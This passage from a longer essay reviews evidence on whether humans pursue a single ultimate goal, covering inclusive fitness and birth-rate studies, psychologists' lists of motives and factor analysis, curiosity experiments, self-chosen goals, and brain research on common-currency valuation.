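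Some people die so that others can live. In 1941 Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest imprisoned at Auschwitz, volunteered to take the place of another prisoner whom the guards had selected to die. As a Christian, Kolbe presumably expected a life after death, so he may have thought he would in a sense survive. But he was not trying to keep his body in balance, and people who expect no afterlife have also died for others.

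Keramati and Gutkin recognise that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. They suggest that, in evolutionary terms, survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that an animal may give it up when the two conflict. That could explain why a mother runs into a burning house to save her son, but not why Kolbe, who had no children, died for a man he was not related to.

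## Reproduction: what evolution selected for and what people want

When a mother dies saving her son from a fire, copies of many of her genes survive in him. Natural selection favours a trait only if it helps the people who have it, or their relatives, to leave descendants. If natural selection produced human motives, perhaps all of them serve the spread of genes. On this view, a man's ambition at work raises his income, which helps him attract a partner and feed his children, and even his taste in music may help him win allies.

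Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, defended this idea in 1988. He wrote that the variety of social systems within a species simply results from following one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, quote this remark in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) and reject the approach behind it. They think it confuses natural selection, which looks rather like the pursuit of a goal, with the goals organisms have.

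### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Biologists measure reproductive success by more than a person's own children, because relatives carry copies of many of the same genes. A person's *inclusive fitness* is the number of children she has without relatives' help, plus the extra children her relatives have because of her help. Each extra child counts for less the more distant the relative is.

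In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection will favour helping a relative:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of children the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra children the relative has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, and for first cousins it is ⅛.

Suppose a woman gives away so much food that she has one fewer child, and the person who gets it has three more. If that person is her brother, *r* × *b* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses, so selection favours a tendency to help. If it is her cousin, the result is ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against it.

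### Carrying out adaptations

Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies will spread, but people can have those tendencies without wanting to spread their genes. Suppose that some of our distant ancestors had a stronger taste for sweet fruit and raised 2.1 children on average, while others raised 2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each child took after one parent. If one person in a thousand had the taste at first, about 12% would have it after 100 generations and about 95% after 200. The taste would spread because people who liked fruit more had more children, who inherited the liking, even if nobody wanted more descendants.

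The inherited mechanisms that selection builds in this way are called adaptations. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) concludes that "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers," a line Yudkowsky helped make well known. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some adaptations work by pursuing goals, but think these are goals like staying warm or protecting one's baby. If a woman salts her eggs, they see little point in asking how the salt raises her fitness. They would ask what makes people like salt, and how that liking suited our ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding it.

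People can carry out adaptations flexibly. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution gave him hunger rather than this specific habit, and he worked out the rest.

Sexual desire shows the difference between the two views most clearly. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and looked after the babies that followed would leave descendants, whether or not they had wanted children beforehand. Contraception broke the link between sex and having children. If people wanted sex only as a means to reproduction, they would lose interest in it whenever they used contraception, just as the nurse would lose interest in night shifts if they stopped paying more, but people plainly don't. Tomasik (2014) lists sex with birth control alongside junk food and video games as ways to obtain rewards without the benefits that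 used to come with them. He adds that he doesn't care about spreading his genes for its own sake, though he knows how his desires evolved.

Tooby and Cosmides also say that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any system that processes information. This seems too strong. A man who has read about genetics can decide to leave as many descendants as possible, and a few sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children. But such men are rare, even though a donor gives up very little and other people raise the children. If everyone's root goal were to spread their genes, men would pay to donate, but sperm banks in the United States pay their donors.

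### Falling birth rates

The world's average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, according to Science News' *Pronatalists want more babies. Their solutions aren't rooted in science*. Because much of the world became richer over the same period, many people could have afforded to raise more children than their grandparents did. Some have fewer than they would like, but Revista IDEES's *el descens mundial de la fecunditat* reports that people around the world consistently say in surveys that they want only about two.

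Having fewer children doesn't always mean leaving fewer descendants. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that reproduced as fast as it could would not succeed in the real world. If one couple has two children and eight grandchildren, and another has four children and six grandchildren, the first couple has spread more genes.

The evidence for such a trade-off is mixed. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* examined three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found one, though it differed between landowning and landless families. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* found none in birth records. Researchers have to count later generations to learn whether having fewer children today leads to more descendants.

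### Four generations in Sweden

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish registers to trace, through 2009, the biological descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929.

Members of the cohort who grew up in small families did better at school, went to university more often and earned more. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more, enough to move an average pupil above roughly 63% of the class. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off, and some of it reached the great-grandchildren of the couples who had kept their families small.

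But it didn't bring more descendants. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of those couples were no more likely to survive or marry, and they didn't have more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they estimated how many more children that descendant would probably have and multiplied the number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A granddaughter likely to have two more children, for example, adds 2 × ¼ = 0.5. Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, even for the largest families. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised fitness.

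The study covers one part of Sweden and did not assign family sizes at random. Healthier couples may have had more children and healthier ones, which would hide some of the harm of having a large family. But that harm would have to be very large for one or two children to be the best number.

Goodman and colleagues also counted only direct descendants, and a childless woman can raise her inclusive fitness by helping her sister. But to make up for two children of her own, she would have to help her sister have four extra children. Hardly anyone can be doing this in a population where nearly all families are small.

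A defender could reply that the benefits of a small family take more than four generations to appear. In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) used genealogical records from two Swiss parishes to estimate how much 2,230 people born before 1735 had contributed to the local gene pool by 1990, about ten generations later. The number of grandchildren was the best predictor. The number of children was less precise, but it didn't systematically overstate the contribution of people with large families, as it would have if their children had each left fewer descendants. This makes it less likely that small families have a large benefit that appears only after several generations. But these villagers didn't face the modern costs of education, so the study can't show whether small families will lead to more descendants for people living now.

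### Responding to local costs

Behavioural ecologists, who study how people adapt to their surroundings, have a different defence. They expect people to adjust their behaviour to local conditions and so try, "consciously or unconsciously", to maximise their fitness (Cully and Shenk, 2024, *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*). For example, where farmers have plenty of land but not enough labour, people often marry early and men often have several wives. Where land is scarce, couples are more likely to be monogamous and to invest in fewer children.

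Modern conditions make each child expensive. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains that children no longer help produce what the family lives on, that relatives are less available to help, and that skilled work requires a long education. Because children now face fewer dangers, parents can also be more confident that what they spend on a child will not be wasted.

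The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan uses these costs to explain why people now have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. As Goodman and colleagues describe his theory, wealth and status used to bring more surviving descendants, so selection favoured people who strove for both and balanced these goals against having more children. Today nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, but people still strive for wealth and status.

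Kaplan's theory fits the Swedish results and may well be the right explanation for small families. But under this theory, people are not pursuing the spread of their genes. A couple who stop at two children so they can pay for university are giving up fitness for their children's success. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists Kaplan's theory among those in which low fertility is not adaptive. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* says behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies are unlikely to be maximising their fitness.

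Nor do more successful people reliably have more children. In the Swedish study, cohort members from well-off families, especially men, had more children than others, but the next generation did not. In Estonia, women with only a primary education had the most children, and their average peaked at 2.8 for those born in 1959, according to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*.

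People in some societies may still behave *as if* they were maximising fitness. Tooby and Cosmides can accept this, since they hold that people's behaviour promotes their fitness either because present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to our adaptations, or by coincidence. Someone who assumed that people maximise fitness might therefore predict family sizes fairly well in some farming villages and badly in modern Uppsala.

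### Why selection would leave several desires

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that a single desire for fitness, though it might seem simpler, could not have worked in place of separate desires for food, sex, warmth and the welfare of one's children, because none of our ancestors could have told which actions raised their fitness.

The monkey could correct its expectations of juice because the juice came soon after the light. A woman could not have learned in the same way whether sharing food with her brother raised her fitness. She would have had to wait for grandchildren and great-grandchildren and compare their number with how many there would have been if she had kept the food, and she would have died long before then.

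Her family could not have taught her either, because selection favours different amounts of help from each person's point of view. Suppose that helping her brother would cost her one child and bring him 1.5:

| Person | Selection favours wanting her to help if | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | ½*b* > *c* | 0.75 < 1, so no |
| Her brother | *b* > ½*c* | 1.5 > 0.5, so yes |
| Their mother | *b* > *c* | 1.5 > 1, so yes |

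Her brother and mother would both encourage her to help more than is good for her own inclusive fitness. The table also shows that "the spread of one's genes" would not be a single goal that everyone shares, since even members of the same family would want different outcomes.

Our ancestors could not have relied on one simple sign of fitness instead. Sex leads to children, but children conceived with a brother are more likely to be unhealthy. A woman who avoided her brother altogether would also lose out, because helping him can increase her own fitness. And as Cosmides and Tooby point out, the tastes that help her choose food would not help her choose a mate.

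Selection doesn't require anyone to work out these relationships. People who were wary of snakes left more descendants than people who weren't, so the wariness spread over many generations. Someone who inherits it can avoid snakes without ever seeing anyone die of a bite.

This is a strong argument against a single desire for fitness. Cosmides and Tooby also use it to argue that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, but it is less conclusive there. A single learning process might be enough if selection had supplied it with many separate rewards, such as sweet tastes, warmth and a baby's smile. A hedonist can accept this and say that selection made many things pleasant but left people with one ultimate desire, for pleasure. Sober and Wilson's argument about reliable parents is one reason to doubt the hedonist's view.

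## Many basic motives: the lists psychologists have drawn up

If natural selection left people with several separate desires, psychologists should be able to identify them. William James and William McDougall tried around 1900. They counted something as a human instinct if all people and some animals had it and it seemed to help with survival. Later psychologists used other methods and came up with different lists.

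The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray published a list of about twenty needs in 1938, including achievement, order and play, after he and his colleagues had studied some fifty young men in depth. In 1943, Abraham Maslow proposed five levels of need: bodily needs, safety, love, esteem and "self-actualization", or becoming everything one is capable of being. He thought the lower needs usually had to be fairly well satisfied before the higher ones took over. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) rebuilt his hierarchy on evolutionary theory. It largely kept the bottom four levels but replaced self-actualization with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting, according to ASU News' *Maslow's pyramid gets a much needed renovation*.

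Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, asked people in many countries how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of *self-determination theory*, named three psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), competence and relatedness (feeling close to other people). Steven Reiss, at Ohio State University, identified sixteen basic desires by analysing questionnaires. He believed that everyone has all sixteen but people rank them differently.

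| List | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Murray's needs | About 20 | Interviews and tests with some fifty men |
| Maslow's hierarchy | 5 levels | Theory and clinical experience |
| Schwartz's values | 10, later 19 | Theory, then ratings of values in many countries |
| Self-determination theory | 3 | Theory, then experiments and surveys on motivation and well-being |
| Reiss's desires | 15, later 16 | Factor analysis of questionnaires |
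| Kenrick and colleagues | 7 levels | Evolutionary theory |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the lists answer different questions. Murray and Reiss asked what people want, while Deci and Ryan asked what people need to do well. A person can need something without wanting it, as sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. Kenrick and colleagues left out self-actualization because they didn't think it was fundamental in evolution, but someone may still paint for the sake of painting.

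Even people who ask the same question get different answers, though. *Motives validation* reports that psychologists haven't agreed on which motives there are or how many. Its researchers derived another list from evolutionary theory and checked it with 500 people in the UK. Like Reiss, they used factor analysis, which confirmed 14 of the 15 motives they expected. Hunger, lust, status and curiosity have close counterparts on Reiss's list, but disgust doesn't, and Reiss's desire for vengeance has no obvious counterpart on theirs.

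### How factor analysis counts motives

*Factor analysis* finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in the same way. Suppose a questionnaire contains two statements about food ("I love to eat" and "I think about meals a lot") and two about company ("I love parties" and "I hate being alone"). If people who agree strongly with one food statement usually agree with the other, but their answers about food barely predict their answers about company, the simplest explanation is that people differ in two underlying desires, one for food and one for company. These desires are the *factors*.

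We can measure the size of a factor by how many questions' worth of variation it accounts for. With four questions, the sizes add up to four. Suppose the correlation between the two statements in each pair is 0.6. In a simple version of the method, the sizes then depend on how closely the food answers are related to the company answers:

| Correlation between food and company answers | 1st factor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
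|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A common rule is to keep only factors larger than 1, since a smaller one accounts for less of the variation in answers than a single question. By that rule, the first row contains two motives and the second only one, a sort of general appetite for life. A cut-off of 0.7 would give two in both. Other researchers use a scree plot, which shows the factors' sizes in descending order, and keep those that come before the line flattens out, though people can disagree about where that is.

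The number of desires psychologists find also depends on the questions they ask. A questionnaire with nothing about music can't reveal a desire for music, and one with ten statements about sweet food and ten about salty food might well show two desires where Reiss found one.

### From 328 statements to fifteen desires

*Toward a Comprehensive Assessment of Fundamental Motivation* (Reiss and Havercamp, 1998) describes how these choices were made. Reiss identified 25 motives from earlier theories and books on mental illness. He dropped thirst, because it explains little of people's daily behavior, and wrote statements for the other 24. Over two months, friends, relatives and colleagues suggested more statements, bringing the total to 328. All the statements were meant to concern things people want for their own sake, so the list included "Sex is very important to me" but nothing about sex as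 a way of getting to know somebody.

The researchers gave the questionnaire to 401 people. Their theory predicted 24 factors and the scree plot suggested 12. They tried every number from 10 to 20 and chose 15 because that solution was "easiest to interpret". They then revised the statements and gave them to 380 other people, and 17 factors were easiest to interpret. After another revision and another 341 people, they arrived at 15 again. Reiss later added a sixteenth desire, the desire to save things.

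Some of the boundaries between desires were also a matter of judgement. Statements about romantic love grouped with those about sex, and statements about money with those about power. No separate factor appeared for helping others. In the main questionnaire, Reiss and Havercamp combined pain and anxiety into one scale and gave up on a separate one for frustration. They kept all three separate in a version that carers filled in for people with intellectual disabilities. No factor for social contact emerged in that version, but they included a scale for it because they thought the desire was important.

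Even so, there is evidence that the fifteen desires aren't arbitrary. When Reiss and Havercamp tested the 15-factor model on a further 398 people, it fitted closely. They had made the test easier to pass by first removing statements that didn't belong clearly to one factor, but the model should still have failed if people's answers had no such structure. The fit doesn't establish the exact number of factors, because they didn't report whether 13 or 17 would have fitted the new answers about as well.

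Factor analysis also finds only desires that vary from person to person. If everyone wanted equally strongly to breathe, statements about breathing would form no factor. Reiss and Havercamp ran into this problem when nearly everyone agreed with the statement "My personal honor is very important to me." They reworded it to say that honour was *foremost* in guiding the person's behaviour, hoping for more disagreement.

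The fifteen desires were largely unrelated. None of the 105 correlations between pairs of desires was above 0.29. This is some evidence, though not strong, against a theory that one desire on the list is the goal behind all the others. According to Ohio State News' *fundamental goals and values identified*, Reiss mentioned Freud's view that sex was everyone's primary goal. If people wanted power only as a means to sex, we might expect those who cared most about sex to want power most. But they might not if people disagreed about what attracts a partner.

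It is weaker still against hedonism. Many of the statements begin with "I enjoy" or "I love", and Reiss and Havercamp suggest that people differ in how much they *enjoy* each goal. A hedonist can accept the whole list and call it fifteen sources of pleasure. Reiss says that people want these things for their own sake, but to accept this we have to trust that people can tell an ultimate desire from an instrumental one when they fill in a questionnaire.

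### Which needs matter in satisfying events

The American psychologist Kennon Sheldon and colleagues (2001) asked students to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period, such as the past month, rather than to say what they wanted. The students then rated how much the event had involved each of ten experiences drawn from several rival theories: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, physical health, pleasure and stimulation, self-actualization or meaning, popularity or influence, and money or luxury.

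Across three studies, autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, and self-esteem was the other strong candidate. Money and popularity came near the bottom. Self-esteem came first among the American students and relatedness came first in a South Korean sample, but the general pattern was similar in both countries. It was also similar when the researchers asked about *unsatisfying* events and what had been missing from them.

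The result supports self-determination theory, except that self-esteem, which isn't one of the theory's three needs, also rated highly. But this method can test only the candidates that researchers include. When other psychologists later added morality to the list, people often rated it as high as the three needs, or higher, in their best experiences.

Money's low position is also a reason not to treat a list of needs as a list of goals. In the surveys of happiness and choice, people often chose a better-paid job even when they expected to be happier in the other one. So people may pursue money much harder than they would if they went only by their most satisfying moments.

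### Can one need make up for another?

If friendship mattered only because it produced the same thing food does, enough friendship should make up for going hungry. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) studied how needs combine, using Gallup polls of 60,865 people in 123 countries from 2005 to 2010. The survey covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Most of the questions were simple, such as whether the person had felt respected the day before or had someone to count on in an emergency.

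People who had met more of their needs reported higher well-being in every region of the world. The link between well-being and any one need was also largely the same whether or not the other needs had been met. Suppose that having enough food raises a person's well-being by 2 points and having friends raises it by 1. On a strict reading of Maslow, friends should add little to a hungry person's well-being. If the two needs were substitutes, friends should add less for someone who is well fed, because food would already have provided some of the same benefit. Tay and Diener found something closer to a simple sum, in which friends add 1 point whether or not the person is hungry.

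In a plain sum, however, a large gain in friendship can offset a loss of food, even though friendship does nothing about hunger. Diener compared needs to vitamins, which a person requires in several kinds. A sum doesn't by itself support that comparison, because extra vitamin D can't make up for the lack of vitamin C that causes scurvy.

Two other findings support it better. Tay and Diener found that three kinds of well-being were linked to different needs. How people rated their lives overall was most closely linked to food and shelter, while positive feelings were most closely linked to social support and respect. A well-fed but lonely man may rate his life highly and still seldom laugh, and more food won't change that. In 2006, Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reported that people were better off if their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were met about equally. Someone who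 scored 4, 4 and 4 on these needs would tend to report higher well-being than someone who scored 6, 5 and 1, though both total 12.

These are correlations from surveys, and cheerful people may be more likely to say that others respect them. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people must meet their needs in a fixed order. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people can report good relationships and self-actualization even if they haven't completely met their needs for food and safety. He called this an important departure from Maslow, but Maslow had already written that most people are partly satisfied at every level at once. Maslow guessed that an average citizen might have met 85% of his bodily needs and 10% of his need for self-actualization.

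### Well-being as the yardstick

Sheldon's studies and Tay and Diener's both test a need by whether meeting it goes with feeling good or being satisfied. Self-determination theory includes this link in its definition of a need. Martela and Ryan (2023) describe psychological needs as types of satisfying experience that are essential for psychological health and well-being. This can make it look as if well-being is the single goal after all, with autonomy, competence and relatedness as three means to it.

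That would follow only if people sought the three experiences *because* they bring well-being, which neither study tested. Their well-being may simply come from getting what they wanted, like the pleasure of Butler's eater.

The measure also misses any goal that harms the well-being of the people who pursue it. The mother in Hume's example, who ruins her health nursing a sick child, might never mention those months if Sheldon asked for her most satisfying event. A list of needs built this way will tend to overstate how much human motives aim at well-being.

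### Curiosity

Curiosity appears on Reiss's list and several others. It is hard to reduce to another motive because people want to know things that are of no use to them. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked, and another in which monkeys gave up juice to find out sooner what reward was coming.

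Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, investigated what curious people are looking for. They analysed how 57 people moved through a maze of 61 pictures. Below each picture were three discs, and clicking on one led to another picture or, sometimes, back to the same one. Three of the pictures were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. Everyone found the same goal, because the other two were almost impossible to reach. The researchers had randomly chosen how much that goal would pay each person.

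One disc on the way to the goal led into a region of 50 pictures with no money in it. There, two of the three discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the main route. The region works rather like a television with endless channels. Three kinds of curiosity could draw a person in:

- *Novelty* is high when the person has seldom seen the picture before.
- *Surprise* is high when the picture was unlikely, given the last picture and the disc she clicked.
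- *Information gain* is high when the picture teaches her a lot about where the discs lead.

Information, surprise and novelty change differently over time. Once someone has worked out that a disc leads to any of the 50 pictures with equal probability, she learns almost nothing from each click, so she would lose interest if she wanted information. Each picture is still a 1-in-50 event, so the surprise continues. The pictures also stay fairly novel, because there are so many that she sees each one less often than those on the main route.

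The participants stayed interested. Those whose goal paid only 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and they searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. Some of those who had found the 4-franc goal also went back into the region, though they knew nothing paid more. They weren't just lost, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards reconstruct the entire path to the goal and most of the others knew much of it.

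Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted a computer model of each kind of curiosity to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model described most people best, and the information-gain model came second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

The researchers used models with about 30 adjustable numbers, and they regard the winning model as a good summary of what people did, but not necessarily of how they think. Other experiments have pointed to surprise, information gain or a sense of progress instead. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that the best way to explore depends on the surroundings, so different experiments may bring out different kinds of curiosity. In their simulations, agents that sought both novelty and information did nearly as well as possible in every kind of environment.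 If people also seek both, curiosity may be more than one motive.

A hedonist can say that new pictures are pleasant to look at, and the experiment doesn't rule this out because it recorded clicks, not feelings. It is harder to explain the behaviour of the people with the 4-franc goal by money or bodily needs. Curiosity very likely evolved because it helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, but these people kept looking even though the pictures could help them do neither.

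### Goals people choose for themselves

Every list so far treats people's basic motives as given. But many people devote their lives to something they once had no desire for. A mathematician can't have wanted to prove a theorem before she had heard of the subject, and new parents often say that having a baby changed what they care about. Someone who believes in a root goal can say that these new desires are means to an old end. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that people may instead make new ends for themselves. He thinks the search for a single objective behind all intelligent behaviour may be misguided.

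In his model, an agent first picks a goal and then earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. To pick the goal, it uses the reward prediction error, the signal that dopamine neurons seem to carry. It looks for the goal with the highest *expected* prediction error, adding up all the errors on the way to the goal and counting later ones for less. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula:

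expected prediction error = value of pursuing the goal − value the agent currently expects

Imagine a pianist choosing what to practise:

| Piece | Value of pursuing it | Value she expects now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she already plays well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A slightly harder one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She picks the slightly harder piece. As she learns it, her expectation rises until the difference is gone, and she moves on. Under this rule, she also can't cheat by deciding to find everything rewarding, because she would then expect a reward everywhere and nothing could turn out better than expected.

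Once it knew what to expect from each, an agent following only this rule would rate a café that always serves good coffee the same as one that does so half the time. Gershman therefore considers a mixture of value and expected error. With equal weights, the score is the value minus half of what the agent expects. The reliable café scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the unreliable one 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the agent goes to the reliable one, as most people would.

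Expecting to do better than one expects is odd, because if the pianist can foresee that the harder piece will go well, she should already have raised her expectation. Gershman avoids this problem by assuming that the old estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent chooses. That makes the mathematics work, but it doesn't explain how a person would know which goals will go better than she thinks.

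Gershman cites some evidence from children. When researchers told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when invited to do it as a game, they tended to jump for a high one. Adults do similar things. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who held the record for most pubs visited, with 46,495. Once people have adopted such a goal, they pursue it sensibly and often stubbornly, even if they had no particular reason to choose it.

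These examples show that people set themselves arbitrary goals, but not that they choose them by Gershman's rule. He says that experiments have yet to test whether the rule predicts the goals people pick. People do seem to prefer tasks at which they are improving, as the rule implies, but a desire for competence would also explain that.

Gershman's model does have one fixed part, the rule for choosing goals. He also notes that we can always redescribe such an agent as having a single, unchanging reward if we count its inner state, including its current goal, as part of its situation. But we can't work out what someone wants from the rule unless we know what she already expects, and two people who follow it may end up with no goals in common. The rule also doesn't make every goal a means to something else. The pianist who picked the harder piece because of a prediction error may now want to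 play it well for its own sake.

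## Whether the brain values everything on one scale

A person with several basic motives still has to choose between them. Someone with a free evening may want to see a friend, work overtime and go to bed early, but she can't do all three. According to one theory, her brain gives each option a value on a single scale, called a *common currency*, and she takes the option with the highest value.

Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover argued in 1996 that animals pursue goals that differ in many ways, but that for choice to be orderly, the worth of every goal "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Common Currencies' *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about a scientific review of the same name, replies that some other mechanism might also produce orderly choices, such as separate needs competing for control without a shared scale. Researchers therefore have to look for a common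 scale in the brain to find out whether it uses one.

### Reading an exchange rate from choices

We can't ask a monkey how much it values apple juice, but we can find out how much of another juice it will accept instead. Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal. A researcher keeps offering one drop of A and varies the amount of B:

| Offer | How often the monkey takes B |
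|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | 0% |
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 15% |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | 50% |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 90% |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 100% |

The monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B, so it values a drop of A three times as much as a drop of B. If value rises in proportion to the amount, two drops of A are worth six of B. The monkey should therefore choose two drops of A over five of B, but choose seven of B over two of A.

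So far this describes only the monkey's behaviour, which would be as-if maximisation unless something in its brain also tracked the exchange rate.

### Neurons that follow the exchange rate

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. In one example, the monkey treated one unit of its preferred juice as equal to about 4.1 units of the other.

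Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of neuron from these recordings:

- *Offer value cells* followed the value of one particular juice on offer.
- *Chosen value cells* followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.
- *Taste cells* responded to which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount.

The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common scale. If one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B to a monkey, such a cell responds about equally when the monkey takes either amount, although the taste and quantity differ. Its response also doesn't depend on whether the monkey has to look left or right to get the juice.

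Neurons in this region also respond to other trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Karli Watson and Michael Platt in which male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. The neurons' responses reflected the combined value of the juice and the picture. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that as monkeys consumed rewards, they tired of some faster than others, and both their choices and the neurons' responses changed accordingly.

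People with damage to the region are also more likely than others to choose one food over a second, the second over a third, and then the third over the first. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off a similar area in mice (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020), the rates at which the mice traded one juice for another became erratic.

### Snacks, trinkets and money

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human studies use brain scanners, which measure changes in blood oxygen. For *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009), Chib, Rangel and colleagues scanned people who had gone without food for four hours. The participants made real decisions about buying snacks, trinkets and gambles for money, with an 80% chance of receiving each item. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a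 region low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose with the value of all three kinds of goods.

This doesn't yet show that the region uses one scale. A region could respond more to better sandwiches and more to larger sums of money, yet respond twice as strongly to $4 as to a sandwich the person values at $4. It would then track the value of sandwiches and of money without putting them on the same scale. A stricter test is whether the region responds equally to two things that the person values equally.

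Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher ran such a test in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011). People chose between certain and risky amounts of food and money, which showed how much food they treated as equal to a given sum. Activity in part of the hypothalamus tracked only the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked only the value of money. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked both on the same scale. Another team had found a similar match between the value of money and the value of time spent looking at attractive faces.

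In their 2012 review, *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher combined 13 brain-scanning studies. For each study, they marked the point in the brain where activity most closely followed value, and these points lay close together. They concluded that a small region in that area tracks value in a common currency. But as the blog Common Currencies notes, every experiment in the review used money as at least one of the rewards. People are used to putting prices on snacks and trinkets, and may find it much harder to compare a friend's trust with a night's sleep.

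The region might instead respond to excitement, since people find large rewards exciting. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) tested this by combining 206 scanning studies with 3,857 participants. A region that tracks excitement should respond strongly to large losses as well as large gains. Several regions seemed to do this, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum mostly showed more activity for better outcomes. Bartra and colleagues could compare the location of activity across studies but not its strength, so they could not check exchange rates.

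Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, had 20 people choose between two tones, two coloured patterns, or a tone and a pattern. Each option's chance of earning money changed during the experiment. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked an option's value whether people heard it or saw it. Some parts of the orbitofrontal cortex tracked only the value of tones, and others only the value of patterns.

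When the researchers told people which option to choose, the separate signals in the orbitofrontal cortex disappeared, so those signals were not just responses to sounds and colours. The result supports a shared signal alongside more specific ones. But both tones and patterns paid in money, so the result is little evidence of how the brain compares money with food or company.

### Choosing without a common scale

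Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses in this way. They accept that it may work out values when it has to, but think this is difficult and usually unnecessary. A thirsty person doesn't need to value an orange and a car to know which to take. They point out that shoppers can take a long time to choose between brands of tuna, though their time is worth far more than the money they might save. This would be odd if their brains routinely put time and money on one scale.

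People could choose by rules of thumb instead. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and compare sizes only if the rents are close. She would never work out what either flat was worth to her overall. In laboratory studies, people do tend to compare all the options on one feature before they look at the next.

An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning method strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. The strengths may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the strengths don't reflect that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

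An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn which option to choose without learning its value on a common scale. Suppose option A wins $1 on 75% of tries and B on 25%, while C loses $1 on 25% of tries and D on 75%. Someone who learns about A and B together, and about C and D together, will come to prefer A to B and C to D. She should also prefer B to C, because B gains 25 cents on average and C loses 25 cents. But people offered a choice of this kind in the experiment tended to pick the option that lost money. They may have learned how good each option was relative to its partner, but that would not put all four options on a common scale either.

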